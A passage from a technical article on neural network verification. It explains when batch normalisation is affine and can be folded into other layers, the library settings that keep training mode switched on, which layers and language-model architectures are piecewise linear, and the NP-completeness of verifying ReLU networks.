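Ioffe and Szegedy write that at inference "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically", so after training they replace the batch statistics with fixed estimates for the whole training set, averaged over many batches. Software usually gathers running statistics during training instead. By default, the PyTorch library moves each stored value a tenth of the way towards the latest batch's value after every training batch.

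With μ and σ² constant, the formula simplifies. Let

s = γ/√(σ² + ε) and c = β − sμ.

The layer then computes y = sx + c, with one s and one c for each unit or channel. This makes it affine, although Ioffe and Szegedy use the looser term "linear transform".

A batch normalisation layer is affine at inference even if its stored statistics are inaccurate. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* sets a new layer's running mean to 0 and its running variance to 1. A network that still uses these initial values may classify badly, but its normalisation layers are affine. They are also affine if γ is negative or zero, although a zero γ makes the output constant.

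In the running example, unit 1 has s = 4/2 = 2 and c = 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, and unit 2 has s = 1/0.5 = 2 and c = 0 − 2 × 1 = −2.

### How the statistics place the boundaries

Fixed statistics still help to determine where one piece of the network ends and the next begins. A ReLU placed after the normalisation changes formula where y = 0, which happens at

x = μ − β√(σ² + ε)/γ, provided γ is not zero.

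For unit 1 of the running example, this value is 1 − 1 × 2/4 = 0.5, so the unit's boundary in the unit square is the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5. If the stored mean were 2 instead of 1, the boundary would be the parallel line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1.5.

Balestriero and Baraniuk analyse the case β = 0, where the boundary of a unit with weights w is the set of points h with w · h = μ. The distance from a point h to this boundary is |w · h − μ|/‖w‖, so the average squared distance from the data is smallest when μ is the mean of w · h. By using this mean, batch normalisation shifts each boundary to the position closest to the data, without using any labels. The standard deviation does not affect the layer's own boundaries when β = 0, but it changes how the boundaries of later layers bend.

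In an experiment on a residual network with random weights, the boundaries between linear regions were counted near 100 training images from CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. Batch normalisation concentrated boundaries around the photographs but not around random noise with the same mean and variance. Robustness specifications cover neighbourhoods of such photographs, so a verifier may have to handle more unstable units there, though training could change the pattern.

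### Folding the layer into its neighbour

Two affine maps in a row make one affine map, so a batch normalisation layer can often disappear into a neighbouring layer. Let S be the diagonal matrix with the numbers s on its diagonal, and let c be the vector of shifts. If the normalisation follows a dense layer Wx + b, then

S(Wx + b) + c = (SW)x + (Sb + c).

The new weight matrix is SW, which multiplies each row of W by that unit's s, and the new bias is Sb + c. In the running example this gives

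z₁ = 2(2x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1

z₂ = 2(x₁ + x₂) − 2 = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.

At the input (1, 0.5) these are 2 and 1, as before. The network now consists of a dense layer, two ReLUs and a maximum, and it computes the same function apart from small rounding differences in software.

A convolution folds the same way, with every weight in a channel's kernel multiplied by that channel's s. The folded layer usually needs a bias even if the original had none. Designers often leave out the bias before batch normalisation because, in training, adding a constant to every value shifts the mean by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes it.

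Folding gives a verifier fewer layers to process and helps with tools that do not support batch normalisation. It does not tighten interval bounds, because the normalisation acts on each unit separately and each unit's output range follows exactly from its input range.

**Before an affine layer.** If the normalisation comes first, it folds forwards:

W(Sx + c) + b = (WS)x + (Wc + b).

This time s multiplies the columns of W, and the shifts pass through W before joining the bias.

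Forward folding needs more care if the convolution pads its input with zeros. The network adds those zeros after the normalisation, so they do not receive the shift c. Take the kernel (1, −2, 1) from the earlier example, and let the normalisation compute 2x + 3. At an interior position, the three shifts contribute 3 − 6 + 3 = 0. At either edge, one of the three inputs is padding, and the shifts of the other two contribute −6 + 3 = −3.

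The folded convolution would therefore need a constant of 0 inside and −3 at the edges, but an ordinary convolution has one bias per channel. Writing the layer as a matrix with a separate constant for each position solves this, as does padding the input with the value that the normalisation maps to zero, here −1.5. With the folded kernel (2, −4, 2), the first output becomes 2(−1.5) − 4x₁ + 2x₂, whose first term is the required −3. If the input has several channels, each needs its own padding value.

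Some networks apply batch normalisation after the ReLU. It then generally cannot be folded back into the layer before the ReLU, because the shift cannot move through the ReLU, although a positive scale could. For example, 2 ReLU(u) − 1 can equal −1, but a ReLU never returns a negative number, whatever weights and bias come before it. The normalisation must instead be folded forwards into the next affine layer, if there is one.

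For networks with branches, *To Fold or Not to Fold* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) gives a general condition for folding, based on how the layers connect. It uses two searches from the normalisation layer, one tracing connections backwards and the other forwards. Each search stops at every dense or convolutional layer it reaches, but continues through operations such as addition and concatenation, following their other connections too. Folding is possible if at least one of the searches ends at dense or convolutional layers and nowhere else.

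For example, suppose a network concatenates the outputs of two convolutions and sends the result to both a batch normalisation layer and a third convolution. The normalisation can be folded backwards into the first two convolutions, but this changes the input of the third. The third convolution's weights must then be adjusted to undo the change, which is possible if no scale factor s is zero. If a ReLU takes the place of the third convolution, the backward fold fails because the ReLU has no weights to adjust.

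The usual method folds batch normalisation only into an adjacent layer, so it misses cases like this. On a small test network with a skip connection, it folded nothing, while the method of Yvinec and colleagues reduced inference time by 48%. On ResNet-110, a much deeper residual network, the usual method reduced inference time by 49% and theirs by 54%.

The paper's formulas contain errors, so anyone implementing the method should derive the new weights from the formulas above. The paper's bias formula for folding forwards multiplies β, but not the mean term, by the next layer's weights. The paper also divides by σ + ε, where Ioffe and Szegedy divide by √(σ² + ε). For a channel with variance 0.0001 and ε = 0.001, the two denominators are 0.011 and 0.033, so the folded weights would be three times too large.

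Two other operations need care:

- **Addition.** Folding backwards through a sum must scale both branches but add the shift to only one of them. Otherwise the sum counts the shift twice.
- **Max pooling.** A positive scale can move through a maximum, but a negative one cannot. With values 1 and 3 and s = −1, pooling first gives −3, while scaling first gives −1.

A batch normalisation layer directly between two ReLUs cannot be folded into either neighbour, because ReLUs have no weights to absorb it. The layer is still affine, so a verifier that accepts only dense layers and ReLUs can treat it as a dense layer with the diagonal weight matrix S and the bias c. Folding changes the form of the network but does not affect whether it is piecewise linear.

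### Settings that bring back batch statistics

All of this depends on the software using stored constants. The settings that control this differ between PyTorch, Keras (another library for building networks) and ONNX, a file format often used to pass trained networks to verifiers. The PyTorch entries in the table come from the library's source code, and the ONNX entries come from *BatchNormalization*, which describes every version of the operator. The Keras entries are the standard settings.

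| Software | When it uses batch statistics | Default ε | Default momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | In training mode, or if the layer has no running statistics | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| Keras | If the call sets `training=True`, as `fit` does | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| ONNX, versions 14 and 15 | If `training_mode` is 1 (default 0) | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| ONNX, versions 7 and 9 | If the operator has more than one output | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
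| ONNX, versions 1 and 6 | If `is_test` is 0 (the default) | 0.00001 | 0.9 |

Momentum controls how quickly the running statistics change in training. In PyTorch it is the weight of the new value, and in the other two it is the weight of the old one, so 0.1 in PyTorch and 0.9 in ONNX are equivalent. Momentum has no effect at inference, but ε does, so a conversion that substitutes another library's default ε changes the function. A very old ONNX file that omits the flag in the last row of the table is in training mode, which is easy to miss.

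**The model is still in training mode.** In PyTorch, `model.eval()` switches a model to evaluation mode. Without that call, the running example can violate its specification that the output never exceeds 3. At inference, the input (1, 0) gives exactly 3. In training mode, the result depends on the rest of the batch. If (1, 0) is batched with (0, 1), the dense layer gives unit 1 the values 2 and −1, so t = 1.5 for (1, 0), and z₁ is close to 4 × 1 + 1 = 5 when ε is small. If (1, 0) is instead batched with a copy of itself, t = 0 and the output is 1.

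Running a PyTorch model in training mode changes its stored batch normalisation statistics, even if nobody updates the weights. After ten batches at the default momentum, the original values have a share of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, in the stored averages. If someone measures accuracy in training mode and then calls `eval()`, the resulting network is piecewise linear but differs from the one before the measurement. The counter `num_batches_tracked` increases by one with each batch run in training mode, so checking it can reveal the mistake.

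PyTorch's own batch normalisation layer checks only whether it is in training or evaluation mode, so switching off gradient computation does not have the same effect as calling `eval()`. Custom layers may behave differently. For example, the hand-written PyTorch layer in the textbook chapter *Batch Normalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, ignores `eval()` and uses stored statistics only when gradients are off. Many searches for counterexamples use gradients, so with that layer they would search the training version of the network.

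**The layer has no running statistics.** A PyTorch layer created with `track_running_stats=False` stores no running mean or variance, so it uses batch statistics even after `eval()`, as it does in training. Its saved parameters contain no `running_mean` or `running_var`. A PyTorch guide in Debian's *batch_norm.rst* recommends this setting as one way to make batch normalisation work with `vmap`, a function for applying a computation to many inputs at once.

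In evaluation mode, PyTorch's batch normalisation layers use the stored mean and variance if `running_mean` and `running_var` are present, even if `track_running_stats` is `False`. Changing that flag to `False` on an existing layer doesn't remove the stored values.

**The exported file is in training mode.** PyTorch's export function has a `training` argument that defaults to evaluation mode, and the older exporter switched the model to that mode itself. According to PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025), the argument has been deprecated since version 2.6, and users should set the model's mode before exporting. Version 2.9 made the newer exporter the default, so an old script that never calls `model.eval()` may start to write training-mode layers after an upgrade.

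The call to `eval()` has to come before the export. PyTorch's *export utils* warns that calling `train()` or `eval()` on an exported model does not switch its batch normalisation between modes. In a finished file, `training_mode` equal to 1 or extra outputs on the operator indicate that batch normalisation is still in training mode. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) suggests inspecting the file with Netron, a program that displays the network as a diagram.

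In an ONNX file, the mean and variance are inputs to the batch normalisation operator. They normally come from constants in the file, but the format also allows another part of the network to compute them. PyTorch's export option `keep_initializers_as_inputs=True` also lets whoever runs the model supply other values. A proof based on the constants in the file does not cover a run that replaces them.

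### Test-time adaptation

Practitioners sometimes change the statistics deliberately after training. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that a network might adapt to a new kind of data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances". A camera system might do this for night-time images. Recomputing the statistics in deployment is a form of test-time adaptation, and its effect on verification depends on when it happens.

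If an engineer recomputes the statistics once and then freezes them, the result is a new piecewise linear network that needs a new proof. In the running example, suppose new data lower unit 1's stored mean from 1 to 0.5 and nothing else changes, including the weights. Then z₁ = 2y₁ instead of 2y₁ − 1, and the input (1, 0) gives 4, which violates the specification that the original network satisfied.

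If a system recomputes the statistics from every batch it receives, the layer is not piecewise linear, and its output for one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, just as in training. A system may instead normalise with stored statistics and update them slowly between batches. Each input then passes through a piecewise linear network, but a proof about that network applies only until the next update. To cover the updates, the specification would have to allow a range of means and variances. The problem would then no longer be piecewise linear, because the factor s would vary and multiply an activation that also varies.

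### A test with different companions

A simple experiment catches most of these faults by checking whether an example's output changes when its companions do:

1. Run a batch twice and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, another layer is probably random, such as dropout in training mode.
2. Keep one example in the same place and replace all the others with very different ones, such as blank images or noise. Its output should stay the same.
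3. Run a large amount of other data, then repeat the original batch. If the outputs have changed, the software is updating its statistics.

Keeping the batch size constant avoids the small numerical differences that can arise when software arranges the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. The test should cover both the original model and the exported file. By default, PyTorch's exported files accept only inputs of the same shape as the example supplied at export, so that example should contain at least two items.

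A piecewise linear layer must pass the test, but some layers that pass are not piecewise linear. Layer, group and instance normalisation pass because they compute statistics from each example separately, yet they are not piecewise linear. Yvinec and colleagues wrongly include group normalisation among the layers that apply a fixed affine map.

The test is also impossible if a model accepts only one example at a time. Training-mode normalisation is still easy to spot after a dense layer, because every value equals its own mean and the output is β whatever the input. It is harder to spot after a convolution, because one image supplies many values per channel and the outputs look normal. Running the normalisation layer separately on three inputs, 0, v and 2v, shows which mode it is in. An affine layer's output for v is the average of its outputs for 0 and 2v. A layer that computes its statistics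 from the input gives almost the same output for v and 2v, because doubling the input doubles both its deviations from the mean and its standard deviation.

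## Layers that are not piecewise linear, and how to check a whole network

Along a straight line, a piecewise linear function changes slope only at kinks, where it has no derivative. A function of one variable that has a derivative everywhere is therefore piecewise linear only if its graph is a straight line. By this argument, most of the layers in this section are not piecewise linear.

### Curved activations and gates

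Four smooth activations are common:

- sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which rises from 0 to 1
- tanh(u) = 2 · sigmoid(2u) − 1, which rises from −1 to 1
- SiLU(u) = u · sigmoid(u), also known as Swish
- GELU(u) = u · Φ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u

No part of the graph of SiLU or GELU is straight, although both look like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The second derivative of GELU, for example, is (2 − u²) times the normal density, which is zero only at u = ±√2. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) points out that such curvature makes verification harder, because splitting a sigmoid at any point leaves two curved cases, while splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two linear ones.

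The squared ReLU, max(0, u)², is not piecewise linear because it curves for positive u, returning 0, 1 and 4 at u = 0, 1 and 2. This is easy to miss because the graph of the network shows an ordinary ReLU followed by a square. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) uses the squared ReLU in place of SiLU in some of its models. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) proposes activations with simpler arithmetic that needs no exponentials, but they are smooth curves and so are not piecewise linear either.

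Many language models combine a curved activation with a gate. The usual form is SwiGLU, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

W₂(SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The guide credits this design with a 1–2% improvement on language modelling benchmarks for the same amount of computation. SwiGLU fails twice, because SiLU is curved and because the gate multiplies two activations. Replacing SiLU with ReLU would remove only the first problem.

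### Softmax and attention

Softmax turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities pᵢ = e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)). If all the scores except one, z, are held constant, and c is the sum of the other exponentials, the probability for z is e^z/(e^z + c), which equals sigmoid(z − ln c). Softmax is therefore curved for the same reason as sigmoid.

An attention layer has three steps that are not piecewise linear. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, applies softmax to the scores, and multiplies the resulting weights by a third set of activations, the values. Suppose two tokens have one activation each, t and 0, and each token's query, key and value all equal its activation. The first token's scores are t² with itself and 0 with the other token, so its output is t · sigmoid(t²). This output is 0, 0.73 and 1.96 at t = 0, 1 and 2, whereas a straight line between the end values would give 0.98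 at t = 1.

Some newer designs, known as linear attention, leave out the softmax. They are called linear because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. They still multiply queries, keys and values together, so in this example the first token's output would be t³.

### Normalisation that uses the current input

Layer normalisation uses the same formula as batch normalisation, but computes the mean and variance over the features of a single example. For an example with two features, a and b, the outputs with scale 1 and shift 0 are t/√(t² + ε) and its negative, where t = (a − b)/2. These are the same as the outputs of batch normalisation for a batch of two.

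In layer normalisation, b is part of the same input as a, whereas in batch normalisation it belongs to another example. Layer normalisation has no stored mean or variance to switch to, so `eval()` leaves it unchanged, and it is not piecewise linear in training or at inference.

Subtracting the mean of the features is an affine step, and only the division makes the layer curved. RMSNorm omits the subtraction and computes

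yᵢ = γᵢxᵢ/√(m + ε),

where m is the mean of the squared features. With γ = 1 and a negligible ε, it maps (3, 4) to (0.85, 1.13), and it maps (6, 8) to the same point. Since it also maps (0, 0) to (0, 0), an affine function would have to give (3, 4) half the output of (6, 8).

Group normalisation divides an image's channels into groups and computes a mean and variance for each group from that image, so it is not piecewise linear either. Instance normalisation does this for each channel separately, and is piecewise linear only if it uses stored statistics at inference. In PyTorch, this requires creating the layer with `track_running_stats=True`, because the default is `False`.

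### How common piecewise linear networks are today

In 2017, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* stated that piecewise linear networks "represent the majority of networks used in practice". The claim referred to networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers, max pooling and ReLU.

The remark does not hold for language models. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) contrasts GPT-2, which uses layer normalisation and GELU, with LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm and SwiGLU. Neither family is piecewise linear, even without attention. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds that models from GPT-2 in 2019 to DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 are structurally similar, with SwiGLU replacing GELU.

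Models documented in 2026 follow the same pattern. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models are transformers that use RMSNorm and also normalise queries and keys. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the transformer but changes its attention. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RMSNorm and a gate on each attention head based on softplus, ln(1 + e^u), another smooth relative of ReLU. DeepSeek-V4, Laguna and one of the Gemma 4 models also use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly as the input varies, so the output of these models can jump as well as curve. For other language models, Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026) has diagrams and fact sheets for 93 architectures, which are often enough for a first check.

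Convolutional vision classifiers with ReLU and batch normalisation are piecewise linear at inference, but vision transformers are not. Most Gemma 4 models process images with a vision transformer of 150 or 550 million parameters. The 12-billion-parameter version replaces the transformer with a single matrix multiplication on patches of 48 × 48 pixels. This step is affine, but the model then applies layer normalisation, which is not piecewise linear.

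Most networks in verification research are still piecewise linear. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) covers 79 image classifiers from that literature, of which 55 use only ReLU or ReLU with max pooling and the other 24 use sigmoid or tanh. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers in 25 sets of test problems. By those lists, 16 sets contain only piecewise linear layers, eight include curved ones, and one uses the sign function, which has jumps. Researchers choose such networks partly because their tools can handle them, so these counts are weak evidence about the networks that companies deploy.

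### Checking the graph

To decide whether a particular network qualifies, work through its computation graph, the list of operations that the software actually runs.

1. **Export the graph.** Put the model in evaluation mode, export it to ONNX and list its operators. Layer names in the source code are less reliable, because one layer can become several operators. SiLU may appear as a sigmoid and a multiplication, and layer normalisation as a mean, a subtraction, a square, a square root and a division.
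2. **Mark the tensors that depend on the input.** A tensor is an array of numbers passed between operators. Start with the inputs that the specification allows to vary, and mark the output of every operator that receives a marked tensor. Everything unmarked is constant, including the weights. Array shapes should be constant too.
3. **Classify each operator that receives a marked tensor**, using the table below.
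4. **Check the preprocessing** between the data that the specification describes and the first operator in the graph.
5. **Check the specification.** The set of allowed inputs should be a polyhedron, or a finite union of them, and the condition on the outputs should consist of linear inequalities.

| ONNX operators | Type | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemm, Conv, MatMul | Affine | If the weights are constant. A MatMul of two marked tensors is bilinear |
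| Add, Sub, Concat, Reshape, Transpose, Slice, Pad | Affine | If shapes, positions and padding are constant |
| AveragePool, GlobalAveragePool, ReduceMean, ReduceSum | Affine | Sums with constant weights |
| BatchNormalization | Affine | If the mean and variance are constant |
| Dropout | Affine | In evaluation mode |
| Mul | Affine | If at most one factor is marked |
| Div | Affine | If the divisor is constant |
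| Relu, LeakyRelu, PRelu, Abs, Clip, HardSigmoid | Piecewise linear | If slopes and limits are constant |
| Max, Min, MaxPool, ReduceMax | Piecewise linear | One piece for each possible winner |
| Sign, Round, Floor, Greater, ArgMax | Constant between jumps | Not continuous |
| Sigmoid, Tanh, Softplus, Elu, Gelu, HardSwish | Curved | At least one section of the graph is not straight |
| Exp, Log, Sqrt, Erf, Sin, Cos, Pow | Curved | Pow is affine if the exponent is 1 |
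| Softmax, LogSoftmax | Curved | Often removable at the end of a network |
| LayerNormalization, RMSNormalization, GroupNormalization, InstanceNormalization | Curved | They compute their statistics from the current input |
| Attention, LSTM, GRU | Curved | They multiply activations and normally apply curved functions |

A network passes if every operator is affine or piecewise linear, but a network with a failing operator may still be piecewise linear. For example, some code computes a ReLU by multiplying u by the result of the test u > 0, which is 1 or 0. The graph then contains a comparison, whose output jumps, and a product of two marked tensors, but together they compute a ReLU. Replacing them with a Relu operator solves the problem.

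A published list of layers can't replace checking the network's graph, because published tables can be unreliable. For example, the overview table in the VNN-COMP 2026 report lists one object detector as having between 1 and 308 inputs, but the text describes images with 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values. The table gives the same figures for an unrelated benchmark.

The chosen verifier must also support every operator in the network. Of the five verifiers König ran on CPUs, all supported ReLU but only one supported max pooling.

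### Preprocessing

Cropping an image, resizing it by a constant factor, and subtracting a constant mean are affine. Standardising each image by its own mean and standard deviation is curved, for the same reason as layer normalisation. Audio models often receive Mel filterbank values, which measure the energy in different frequency bands. The smaller Gemma 4 models take audio in this form. Computing these values from raw sound is curved because it involves squares and, in many systems, logarithms.

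Preprocessing can stay outside the analysis if the specification describes the preprocessed values directly, but then the proof covers only those values. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 works this way. A language model turns each sentence into a vector, and a small ReLU network with 30 inputs classifies the vector. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the vectors of generated variants with the same meaning. A verifier can prove that the small network classifies every vector in the box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model, which determines whether a new paraphrase's vector falls inside the box.

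### The specification

Verification can handle conditions joined by "and" or "or". *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* shows that one can add them to the network as extra linear and max pooling layers. For example, "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0" is the same as max(a, b) ≥ 0.

A network can be piecewise linear even when the property to be verified is not. The ml4acopf benchmark contains a network that outputs settings for an electric power system, using only matrix multiplications and ReLUs. The specification concerns how badly those settings violate physical constraints, whose formulas involve sines, cosines and squares. The benchmark includes these formulas in the network file because the specification format, VNN-LIB, could not express them. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations, so a valid specification file may be nonlinear.

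**When a final softmax can be removed.** Softmax preserves the order of its input scores, so a specification that only compares classes can use those scores directly. Shi and colleagues define robustness this way, as does *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026).

A threshold such as "the probability of class 1 is at least 0.9" is harder. With two classes, p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(z₂ − z₁)), and the condition becomes

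z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.20,

which is linear in the scores. With three classes, it becomes

e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) ≤ 1/9,

which is not. A lead of 2.5 over the second class is enough if the third is far behind: the scores (2.5, 0, −10) give a probability of 0.92. It is too small if the third class is level with the second, since (2.5, 0, 0) gives 0.86.

No finite list of linear inequalities can describe the condition for three classes exactly, because such a list gives a region with straight edges, and this region's boundary has no straight section. If two different pairs of values for z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₁ both make e^(z₂ − z₁) + e^(z₃ − z₁) exactly 1/9, their midpoint makes the sum smaller, because the exponential curves upwards. It may still be possible to prove a stronger linear condition. For example, if the score for class 1 is at least ln 18 ≈ 2.89 higher than each of the other two, its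 probability is at least 0.9.

A final sigmoid is simpler because each output depends on only one score. The condition sigmoid(z) ≥ 0.9 is the same as z ≥ ln 9.

**Euclidean balls.** Limiting how much each pixel can change gives a box, which is a polyhedron. If the limit is on the Euclidean distance, √(sum of squared changes), the allowed inputs form a ball. A ball is not a polyhedron because it has no flat sides, since the midpoint of any two different points on its surface lies strictly inside it.

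This matters less for methods that only need to minimise affine functions over the input set. Song and colleagues use the standard result that the smallest value of a · x over a ball of radius ε around x₀ is a · x₀ − ε‖a‖. A solver limited to linear constraints cannot represent the ball exactly. It could use the enclosing box instead, and a proof for the box would also cover the ball. With 784 pixels, however, the box's corners are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the proof may fail even if the original specification is true.

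### A numerical test along a line

A quick experiment can reveal a curved layer that the graph check missed. We compute the network's scores at x, x + hv, x + 2hv and so on, where x is an input, v is a direction and h is a small step. For three consecutive values f₀, f₁ and f₂ of one score, the second difference f₀ − 2f₁ + f₂ is zero if the three points lie on a straight line.

Take unit 1 of the running example along the bottom edge of the square, where x₂ = 0 and x₁ = t. Its value after batch normalisation is 4t − 1. With a step of 0.1, the second differences with the original ReLU, and with a SiLU in its place, are:

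| Middle point t | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| SiLU | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.066 |

The ReLU has a kink at t = 0.25, which affects only the two neighbouring second differences, while the SiLU's second differences are all nonzero. In a deep ReLU network, a line may cross so many kinks that few second differences are zero. Smaller steps then help to distinguish kinks from smooth curves and jumps. Halving the step halves the total of the second differences around a kink, here from 0.4 to 0.2. On a smooth curve, it cuts each second difference to about a quarter, and at a jump the second differences do not shrink. Double-precision arithmetic keeps rounding errors well below these values.

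If the second differences stay nonzero along a whole stretch and keep shrinking by a factor of four each time the step is halved, the network can be treated as curved in practice. This does not prove it is curved, because a piecewise linear function can pass through any finite set of points.

Finding no curvature along a line doesn't prove that the network is piecewise linear, because the line may miss the curved part. Hard swish is straight outside the range from −3 to 3, and in single precision a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for an input of 20, so it looks flat there. Testing many lines within the specification's input set reduces the risk of missing a curve, but only the graph check can establish that a network is piecewise linear.

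### Three networks from VNN-COMP 2026

**CIFAR-100 ResNets.** Both residual networks in this benchmark pass the check. They sort 32 × 32 pixel colour images into 100 classes, and each has eight residual blocks, with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and two linear layers. The convolutional and linear layers are affine because their weights are constant. Batch normalisation is affine if the file stores its statistics as constants and leaves training mode off. The residual connections add two marked tensors, which is allowed, and the ReLUs are piecewise linear. The specification limits the change to each pixel and compares the correct class with the 99 others.

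**VGG-16** is a much larger classifier, with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. It also passes the check, because it consists only of convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and max pooling. The specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and the input set is a box in each case.

**A small vision transformer.** The two networks in this benchmark each have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The step that turns image patches into tokens is affine. To make verification easier, the benchmark's creators replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine at inference. Each attention layer still multiplies queries by keys, applies softmax, and multiplies the result by the values. The softmax is in the middle of the network, so comparing the final scores does not remove it. Both networks fail the check,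 although they are about two thousand times smaller than VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues list the softmax in their overview table but not the two products, which appear in the graph as MatMul operators with two marked inputs.

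## Proving properties exactly when every layer passes

If every layer of a network is piecewise linear, a computer can decide in a finite number of steps whether the network satisfies any given linear specification. Carrying out every step usually takes far too long, so practical verifiers are designed to skip most of them.

### One linear program for each activation pattern

Once we fix an activation pattern, each ReLU either returns 0 or passes its input through, each maximum copies one of its inputs, and the network becomes a single affine map. The inputs that follow the pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Finding the worst output for these inputs means maximising an affine function subject to these inequalities, which is a linear program. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size.

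After folding, the running example has z₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and z₂ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, and its output is the larger of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). Suppose both ReLUs are on and the first one wins the maximum. The output is then z₁, and its largest value under this pattern is the solution of

maximise 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, subject to

- 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 ≥ 0 (the first ReLU is on)
- 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 ≥ 0 (the second ReLU is on)
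- 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 ≥ 0 (z₁ is at least z₂)
- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

The largest output for this pattern is 3, at the input (1, 0). Two ReLUs and a maximum of two inputs have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns, and the programs for the other seven give 3, 2, 1.5 and four zeros. Every input in the square follows at least one of the eight patterns, so the output never exceeds 3 and the specification is true. It would be false for any lower limit.

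The method works for any network that passes the check, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns. A network with 300 ReLUs, which is small by current standards, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Why a fast general method is unlikely

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies one list of linear conditions while the network's output satisfies another. In verification, the second list describes a violation, so such an input is a counterexample. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any of them, and finding one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

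The claim is correct, but each half of the 2017 proof has a gap. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) identifies and repairs both gaps, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) is an expanded version of that paper.

One half of the proof is showing that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, since anyone can check it by running the network. But the inputs are real numbers, and they did not rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, which takes a few bits per unit to write down and one linear program to check. This also limits the number of digits needed, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial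 length. Their proof covers every piecewise linear activation, and because their definition does not require continuity, this includes step functions.

The other half has to show that the problem is at least as hard as everything else in NP. Both proofs do this by turning logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete, into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Represent true as 1, false as 0 and "not x" as 1 − x. The network computes each clause as

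1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

where p, q and r are the clause's three terms. This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the clauses, and the output condition requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. If every input is 0.5, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as satisfied, even in a formula that contradicts itself. The construction therefore needs an extra condition that rules out such inputs. Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and a small number ε, which they believed would keep x close to 0 or 1. In fact every x from 0 to 1 meets that condition. With ε = 0.1, for example, x = 0.5 gives 0. Sälzer and Lange require

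ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = 0

instead. The left side equals |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed this half in a longer version of their paper, though not the first half.

Simpler networks do not make the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange prove that it stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, their network computes

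(sum of |xᵢ − ½| over the variables) − (sum of ReLU(1 − p − q − r) over the clauses),

and the question is whether the result can equal n/2 when every input lies between 0 and 1. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and every clause that fails makes the total smaller. The problem also stays hard if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

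If the number of piecewise linear units has a fixed limit, the problem takes polynomial time however many affine units the network has, because the number of patterns is also limited. Only unstable ReLUs count towards that limit, so a very large network with few of them can be easier to verify than a small network with many.

### One program with yes-or-no variables

We can replace the separate linear programs for each pattern with a single program in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. This is a mixed-integer linear program, and general-purpose solvers for these existed long before neural network verification. Tjeng and colleagues gave an encoding that later work still uses.

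Let a ReLU have input z between l < 0 and u > 0, and output r. The encoding adds a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ ua, r ≤ z − l(1 − a).

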